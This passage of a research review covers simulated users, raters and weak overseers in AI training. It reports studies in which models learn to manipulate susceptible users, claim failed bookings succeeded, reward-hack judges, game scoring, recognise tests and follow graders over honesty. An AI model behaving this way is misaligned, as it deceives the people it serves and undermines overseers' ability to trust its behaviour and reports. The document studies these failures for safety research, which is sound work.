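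Chen's dataset contains 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents who were considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. For the main test, Chen took 374 conversations, stopped each at up to three points and had Claude write the customer's next message. A language model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

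| Average error on the scale | Customers who didn't buy | Customers who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Simulator told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Among customers who never bought, 25% of real messages showed resistance, but only 14% of simulated ones did. The customer seemed to be considering a purchase in 22% of real messages and 40% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. A second simulator, from DeepSeek, showed the same pattern.

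Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient nearly removed the average error but hardly changed the gap between the two columns. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to imitate customers losing interest, but not to predict which customers would.

That conclusion is too strict, because a simulator is given the conversation so far but not how it ends. Suppose that at some point half the customers say they are busy and later leave, while the other half ask about the price and later buy. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time. On average, its replies would show more interest than those of the customers who left and less than those of the buyers, which is the pattern in the second row of the table. Chen's measure would therefore show a gap even for a perfect simulator, and the data don't show how much of the observed gap is a real fault.

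The ordinary simulator overestimated interest in both groups. It was most misleading after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained with these simulated customers would learn that pitching works much better than it does.

The study covers one service and only the next message, and no person checked the language model's labels. Unlike the other studies, though, it uses customers who were free to leave and were deciding whether to spend their own money.

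### Training more realistic simulators

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) introduced UserLM, a fine-tuned user simulator, after finding that better assistants made worse role-playing users. When UserLM played the user in mathematics and coding conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They take this as a sign that realistic users are harder to help. But a confusing simulator would also lower the success rate, so testing their interpretation requires a comparison with real people on the same problems.

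UserLM did badly in Zhou and colleagues' customer service comparison. It scored 62.0 on their index, below an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 69.5, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. This fits Suh and colleagues' expectation that a simulator trained on ChatGPT conversations would struggle to play a customer.

HumanLM is trained to match the reasons behind a reply instead of its wording. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, point out that someone can disagree with a proposal by writing "bad idea" or by sarcastically calling it a promising start. A simulator that copies wording may pick up the sarcasm and miss the disagreement. They therefore train HumanLM to describe the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating before it replies. A judge model rewards descriptions that fit what the real user wrote.

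On a benchmark of replies from 26,000 users, HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of the real reply, compared with about 10.4 for the best alternatives. A language model gave those scores, but Wu and colleagues also had 111 people each answer a Reddit post and then rate how closely three simulated replies resembled their own. HumanLM's reply was the closest 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. This is a good test because the people being simulated judged the replies, though it covered a single reply to a post. In customer service, a version of HumanLM trained on opinions scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index.

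Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a particular person. A judge model sees the person's earlier messages, their real reply and a simulated one. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply seems to be. The reward is

$$r=\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

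A judge who can't tell the replies apart gives a 4, which earns a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5 or more all earn 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to exaggerate whatever the judge took as a sign that a reply was human.

Wang and colleagues asked 360 people to pick the real reply over a simulated one. The table shows how often they chose the simulated reply, so a perfect imitation would score 50%.

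| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to copy real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Rewarded for being indistinguishable | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues count the 57% as a win, but people already couldn't identify the real chat messages with the simplest method. Choosing the simulated message more often than the real one suggests some exaggeration despite the cap. The improvement on Reddit is more convincing, although the reward for similar content did just as well there. The test also measures only whether a reply is believable, so a message in which the brother accepts a suggestion could pass even if he would really have rejected it.

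*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on a judge's written criticism as well as its score. The simulator drafts a reply, revises it using the criticism, and is trained on both attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 0.53 to 0.73 across ten benchmarks, ranging from role-play to predicting students' mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored 0.66. These tests are broader than those for the other methods, but they rely on stored answers and judges' scores rather than comparisons with people doing the same task.

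Four methods from October 2026 use language models or trained classifiers to score how realistic a simulator is, and in two of them people check a sample of the scores. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) rewards a simulator when a classifier rates its messages as more likely than not to have come from a real user. It also rewards the simulator for covering the whole task, since it could otherwise sound natural by chatting about something else. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) gives the simulator a numerical description of each user, and measures how natural it sounds, how closely it resembles that user and how much of the variety among users it covers. The paper notes that the method with the best score on one naturalness measure had optimised its prompts using the same categories as that measure.

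*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) also learns a description of each user, but GPT-5.4 mini plays the user, plays the assistant and judges the result. On 100 conversations, the model's judgments matched the researchers' 80.5% of the time when the two simulations' scores differed by one point and 97.4% when they differed by three or more. This shows the judge can recognise large differences, but the researchers left out pairs with equal scores and the original users took no part.

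*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) simulates people receiving calls from a business. It tests whether the simulated people sound real, stay in character and expose weaknesses in a customer service agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the results, and people who checked 500 samples for each measure largely agreed with it. The training reward used some of the same criteria as the tests, so high scores on those criteria are weak evidence of realism.

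## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against simulated feedback

A model trained on simulated feedback can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. It can also amplify small changes in its own behaviour over repeated rounds of training, or learn to behave differently when it detects that a situation is simulated. Comparing simulated people with real ones shows what errors the simulator makes, but not what happens when a model trains on its feedback.

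### Over-optimisation with a known true reward

Studying over-optimisation with real people is expensive, because researchers have to keep asking them whether the answers are still improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by treating the scores of one large reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold model's scores for its answers.

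The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each curve. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ (illustrative values), reinforcement learning reaches its best gain of 1.36 at $d=2.7$. Past $d=7.4$, the model is worse than before training.

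Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000, where it still held.

They attribute the shape of the curve mainly to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise and true quality are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the measured improvement is real. This noise slows progress but can't make the gold score fall. The second kind, which does make it fall, occurs on answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

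Larger proxies and more data both improved gold scores. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

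Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training allows. When data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Letting the model move further than the data can support risks over-optimisation.

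Simulated raters make a million comparisons affordable, but more labels don't remove the raters' biases. These experiments can't measure the effect of such biases because they treat the gold model as correct by definition.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the feedback is wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users they had set up to approve of some harmful answers.

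| Conversation | Why the user approved | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style support | Wanted approval for a harmful habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Couldn't see that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a harmful choice | Had a good experience at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Wanted agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

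The model had already been through safety training and behaved well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Targeting earns the most reward because the model gets approval from both groups. It is also hard to detect. Someone who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

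No real users took part, and the researchers deliberately built in the faulty feedback. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from users who give such feedback, but not how common those users are. A simulator could create the same problem by mistake. If it wrongly predicted that lonely people like being told to give up on their families, training could teach an assistant to give real people who seem lonely that advice, even if they would hate it.

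Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Then they had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it considered harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

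### Mixed simulators and held-out judges

An answer that exploits one judge's mistake may not fool another. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation. If four judges each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving an answer, and their errors were independent, all four would approve it only 0.16% of the time. But real judges share many errors, and in Kohli's study nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

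When several judges score the same answer, it has to satisfy most of them. Several simulated users don't give the same protection, because they usually meet the model in separate conversations and it can learn to treat them differently, as Williams and colleagues' model did. A varied set of simulated users can prepare an assistant for a wider range of people, but it may also teach the assistant a different trick for each user. To prevent this, a developer could have several judges score every conversation, whichever simulator played the user.

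Developers can also keep one judge out of training and use it only to check the results. If the training score keeps rising while this judge's score falls, the model is probably being over-optimised. The check misses errors that both judges share, and it becomes less independent if developers keep choosing whichever version of the model the second judge scores highest. The second judge also has to be given conversations in which the model might cause harm. The standard tests used by Williams and colleagues played no part in training either, but they missed the harm because they didn't include the situations in which the model had learned to cause it.

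### Stopping early and asking again

Early stopping works only if someone notices when real quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts what would happen if developers collected new labels and trained a new reward model before that point. If they divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the predicted gain is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

With the illustrative values used earlier, one round of training to $d=7.4$ gives no gain, while two rounds covering the same distance give a gain of 2.6. This assumes the second round is as productive as the first, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

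In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested repeated expert feedback in two settings. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments in the other. A copy of each model acted as a cheap judge, and a much stronger Claude Opus model stood in for the expert. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% means matching the expert score of a model trained on the expert's ratings throughout.

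| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Train with the cheap judge and stop before the expert's score falls | 8% | 39% |
| Stop at over-optimisation, get new feedback and rewrite the judge's instructions | Up to 35% | Up to 35% |
| Retrain the judge on new feedback at fixed intervals | About 80–100% | 100% |

In the second method, the expert rates about 100 of the model's answers every 50 training steps. When the average rating drops significantly, training stops and the expert provides new feedback for the judge's instructions. This method needed 30 to 50 times fewer expert ratings than training on expert ratings throughout. But most of the gain came before the first stop or soon after it, and on research plans the method did no better than simple early stopping.

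Retraining the judge at fixed intervals worked much better, though it saved less expert time. It achieved the full improvement with a third of the ratings on stories and a tenth on research plans. On stories, as few as a twentieth of the ratings still achieved about 80% of the improvement. The expert's written comments were important, because a judge trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round.

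These results are a good reason to update a judge regularly instead of waiting for its scores to fail, especially since Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. However, they ran each method only once or twice, and their "expert" was another language model. Feedback from an expert model can correct the judge's errors but also passes on the expert's own. If people gave the ratings instead, even the roughly 3,000 that the second method used on stories would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

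### Small changes that build up over rounds

A model can also deteriorate when there is no score to exploit. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text, such as a user's comment, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing that text. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

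Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that optimising a model against simulated feedback can gradually undo its safety training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A smaller Qwen model simulated either an enthusiastic learner or a practical user. They instructed it to be positive, accept refusals and never press for a harmful answer.

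In one version, the student wrote an answer, the simulated user praised it, and the teacher computed its probabilities given that praise. In the other, the user first stated a harmless preference, such as wanting clear explanations, and the student learned to imitate the teacher's answer.

The researchers then tested the model on harmful requests it hadn't seen in training. The original model complied with 31% of the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. After training, the model complied with 55% in the version with praise and 64% in the version with stated preferences. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores how harmful the answers are, the average score rose from 11% to as much as 41%.

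Replacing the simulated user with the single word "Excellent" had an even larger effect. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 97% when the student imitated the teacher's answers. Telling the teacher not to help with the request did not raise compliance. The problem also grew with model size across six Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the extra text slightly changes the first words of an answer, where much of a model's tendency to refuse lies. The student learns that change, and the next teacher adds another. If a model initially complies with 1% of harmful requests and each round multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.5, it would comply with 37% after ten rounds. If the teacher stayed fixed at the original model, the student would learn only the first change and comply with about 1.5%.

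The experiments support this explanation. Compliance didn't rise when the teacher was kept fixed, or when the model was simply fine-tuned on the original safe answers. Fixing the teacher is therefore one remedy, but it gives up the repeated self-improvement that makes the method attractive. RLHF's KL penalty, which compares the model with a fixed starting point, might limit the drift in a similar way.

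The size of the effect depends on the harsh test conditions. The researchers trained the model on harmful requests and reported results from the stage of training with the highest harm scores on a separate set of questions. The simulated user who commented on answers also had to praise all of them, including unsafe ones. A simulated user who could object might have slowed the drift toward unsafe answers.

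Harmless prompts also caused the problem when an algorithm selected them to push the model towards compliance, though randomly chosen ones did not do so by themselves. With the selected prompts and the word "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to as much as 83%.

Reading the model's answers to the 20 harmful requests after each round would have revealed the change. The training answers to the selected harmless prompts might all have looked fine, so developers also need to run separate safety tests between rounds. Tests of general ability would not have shown the change, since scores in mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same.

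### Loss of variety

Repeated training on generated text can also make a model's answers less varied. Suppose an unusual but sensible answer appears 1% of the time. If the next model learns from 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains that answer, in which case the model is unlikely to produce it. Over many generations of models, rare answers disappear, and the model may end up repeating itself or writing nonsense.

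Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw this collapse when they trained for long enough. They excluded any version of the model that wrote nonsense more than 5% of the time, so collapse doesn't explain the rise in harmful answers, which came from models that still wrote fluently.

The remedies also differ, since new human-written text can bring back rare kinds of answer, but a model with varied answers can still be unsafe. Reinforcement learning also narrows a model's answers, but it does so by favouring whichever ones score highest. Ye and Benton had to stop some training runs by hand because the answers collapsed, even when the scores came directly from their expert model.

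### Recognising a simulation

If simulated users are easy to recognise, a model could learn to behave well with them and differently with real people. The simulated participants in PRISM-X wrote much more polished messages than the real ones, so a model often has clues to tell them apart. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from research on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test.

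*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers can count how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, or ask it to tell tests apart from real use. The first method misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run. The share of responses in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the run was part of o3's training and aimed to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The increase appeared in alignment tests, while the rate in capability tests stayed at zero.

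The run shows that a model can become more aware of being tested during reinforcement learning, even when it isn't trained on alignment tests. The run was not an experiment on simulated feedback, so it doesn't show that simulated users or raters cause the increase. It also doesn't show that the model behaved worse with real people.

Apollo Research also showed that reasoning about being evaluated made o3 less likely to break rules covertly. Training against covert actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4%, but mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, so some of the improvement may apply only when the model suspects a test. In a talk about this work, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker said awareness increased even though the team had removed examples of it from the training data.

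Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, test whether a model follows its grader, the system that scores its work, rather than its developer. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

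Before o3's safety training, later versions of the model followed the grader more than earlier ones did. In one test, completing the task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, and the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. The study did not test simulated raters or users, but a model trained with a simulated rater could learn the same habit and act on that rater's preferences only when it expects to be scored.

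A model that recognises a simulation may act more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, or more carefully because it realises that someone is testing its alignment (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In more than half of their runs, most of the models in that study considered whether online services such as GitHub were simulated. Yet in *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in only 6% of dangerous tasks that it carried out step by step, and in 19% when it gave a single response.

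One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs with signs of suspicion and 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious danger may prompt both suspicion and caution. In one run, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a test but carried out the dangerous instruction.

These studies leave open how much of the sim-to-real gap comes from models recognising the simulation. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with a role-player scored lower with other simulated users, but it may just have lacked practice with their messages. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change how recognisable the simulation is while keeping the task and the user's behaviour the same.

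### Starting from real conversations

Developers can make a simulation harder for a model to recognise by starting it from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

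The simulation also predicted whether kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. For those whose frequency changed by at least half, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from difficult prompts. Its worst error was to underestimate a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. This was mostly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in the tools available to the model.

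This method tested models rather than training them, but Suh and colleagues' simulator-free assistant learned in much the same way, from single replies to real conversations. A single reply doesn't show how a model would behave once a simulated user continued the conversation.

After release, the OpenAI researchers ran the same automated checks on real conversations and compared the results with their predictions. Developers who train with simulated users could do the same and have people review a sample of both the simulated and the real conversations. The reviewers might notice faults that the automated checks don't look for, such as an assistant that is honest with simulated users but flatters real ones.

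## Simulating weaker overseers and changing values

The simulated raters and users described so far stand in for people who exist, so researchers can compare the two. Two other kinds of simulation represent future conditions. In one, AI systems are more capable than their human supervisors, and in the other, people's values have changed.

### A small model as the teacher

People can't reliably rate a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem early by having a weak model supervise a strong one. The OpenAI team first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and recorded its labels for new questions, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To find out what the larger model could have achieved, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. The measure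 of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

If the small teacher is right 60% of the time, the large student 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student has only matched its teacher. Burns and colleagues expected students to do better than that because a large pretrained model already has much of the ability a task requires, and the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

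They tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students almost always beat their teachers. On the language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. In reward modelling, the task that matters most for RLHF, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

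Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the teacher's label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess but not in reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without preference labels. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. The team did not train an assistant against the reward model, so the results don't show how well such a model would withstand over-optimisation.

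### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A student model can learn the task from its teacher's labels, or it can learn to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs that students were imitating the teacher in reward modelling. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels.

They also made artificial labels to see which mistakes students copy. When the mistakes were random, the student had no pattern to learn and became much more accurate than its labels. When they built the teacher so that the student could reproduce its predictions exactly, the student hardly improved on it. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's label into every question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term.

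A weak model is a good stand-in for a future human supervisor only if its mistakes are about as easy to copy as a person's. Burns and colleagues suspect that a weak model's mistakes are harder to copy. Pretraining on human writing gives a model far more practice at predicting what people will say than at predicting what a small language model will say. Human raters also make mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as approving whatever sounds confident, which a strong model could easily learn. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but this encouraging result may not hold when the teachers are people.

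The experiments may also be too optimistic because the pretraining text probably included human answers to similar questions, whereas nobody will have written down answers that only a superhuman system can work out. To test how much this mattered, Burns and colleagues tried image models trained on unlabeled pictures. A teacher that was right 56.6% of the time produced students that were right 60.7% and 64.2% of the time, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. Exposure to human answers therefore can't explain the whole effect. They also suggested having eight-year-olds supervise today's strongest models, which would test directly whether human mistakes behave like a small model's.

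### Choosing which labels to trust

Follow-up work has mostly tried to limit the damage from bad labels. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the teacher's errors limit the student and that too much training makes the student fit those errors. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can answer by itself. They use the strong model's answers for those questions and the weak labels for the rest, and report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) likewise treats the problem as identifying which weak labels are correct.

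These methods make sense for questions of fact but are riskier for questions of value, where a model's confidence in its answer is not a reason to stop asking people. As the model gets stronger, this kind of filter would discard the supervisor's judgement more often.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving earlier methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that all nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and that the gain vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated, and now considers designing good tests the main bottleneck.

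The agents could improve their methods because a server scored each one. Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, which a developer won't have once a model's work is too hard for anyone to check. The developer would have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on tasks without them, and The Decoder's report is a reason to doubt that it will.

### Debate before a weaker judge

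Another approach is to help the weak judge make fewer mistakes. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it convincingly.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak language models in place of the human judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued on nine tasks, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They measured how often the judge picked the correct answer from two options. For comparison, the judge also answered alone or after "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

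Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic, debate helped the weaker judges little or not at all. Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate after reading a debate between copies of itself.

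The results were more promising when the model could choose its side. A lone consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models and had no effect with the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising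 them.

Most of the benefit came from approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the more harmful mistake in training because it rewards bad work. A single critique did as well as a longer exchange. The explanation is tentative, though, because there were only five pairs, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

### Training against a weaker judge

These studies tested only whether a debate helps the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on the judge's verdicts. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Flash Lite judged its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing against each solution. The judge votes eight times, so if six votes favour the solution, the solver's reward is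 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| None (the judge solving the problems itself) | 66.7% |
| Judge's verdicts without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdicts with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Burns and colleagues' PGR instead measures the gap from the teacher's own accuracy. On that scale, the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap and the judge with a critic recovered 76%.

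The results after the peak matter more than these two percentage points. Without the critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. The critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps. A developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a method that is safe to run for too long is very useful.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but sometimes cut a good argument short. The limit fixes only one known weakness of one judge. A human judge would have other weaknesses, and developers would have to find those before a critic exploited them.

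*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial persuasion demands too much of a weak judge. It proposes that models instead cooperate to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

### Whether model judges react as people do

Carro and colleagues also directly tested the analogy between weak models and people. Individual judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

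| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Debate helped people, but a researcher who had tested it only on Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemma would have concluded that it was useless or harmful. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people knew less to begin with. The researchers had balanced the group so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people.

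To make the models more comparable, the researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold the same false beliefs. Accuracy then started near 50%, and debate raised it from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. So some models respond to debate much as people do when they start from a similar position. Among the Claude judges with a false belief, however, accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Unlike a mistaken person, who can be glad to learn the truth, a model told to believe something false may refuse to change its mind because it is following its instructions.

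### Models of past centuries

Even if an overseer judges every answer correctly by today's standards, later generations may reject those standards. A model trained on preference data from a society that accepted slavery would have learned to accept it too. Stable Alignment's simulated society couldn't address this problem, because its norms never changed.

*ProgressGym* (2024) uses the past to simulate changing values. It draws on nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained on historical writing, which stand in for the people of each period. It sets three tasks for an alignment method:

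- In PG-Follow, people's values change over time and the method has to keep up with them.
- In PG-Predict, it has to anticipate values that people don't hold yet.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the people it learns from, and the method has to manage the resulting feedback loop.

Ordinary RLHF does not model change over time, so the project provides two kinds of method as starting points. "Lifelong" methods keep updating the model, and "extrapolative" methods extend the trend into the future. Suppose the share of people who condemn a practice rises from 30% to 45% to 60% over three centuries. A model trained once, in the first century, still reflects the 30%. A lifelong method reaches 60%, and a simple extrapolation aims for 75%. Extending the same straight line for another two centuries would give an impossible 105%, so the result depends heavily on what kind of trend the developer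 assumes.

The advantage of using history is that researchers can check a prediction for one century against the model of the next. But that model is trained only on texts that survive, and for most of the nine centuries few people could write. The comparison also can't establish that a change was an improvement, which requires a separate moral judgement. If tolerance declined from one century to the next, an extrapolative method would predict a further decline, and the prediction could be accurate.

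### When people and models learn from each other

The concern behind PG-Coevolve applies to the present as well as the future. People form opinions partly by talking to language models, and developers train the next models on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies whether this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief. In its mathematical model, the two causes of this outcome are the loop and people's excessive trust in what the AI tells them.

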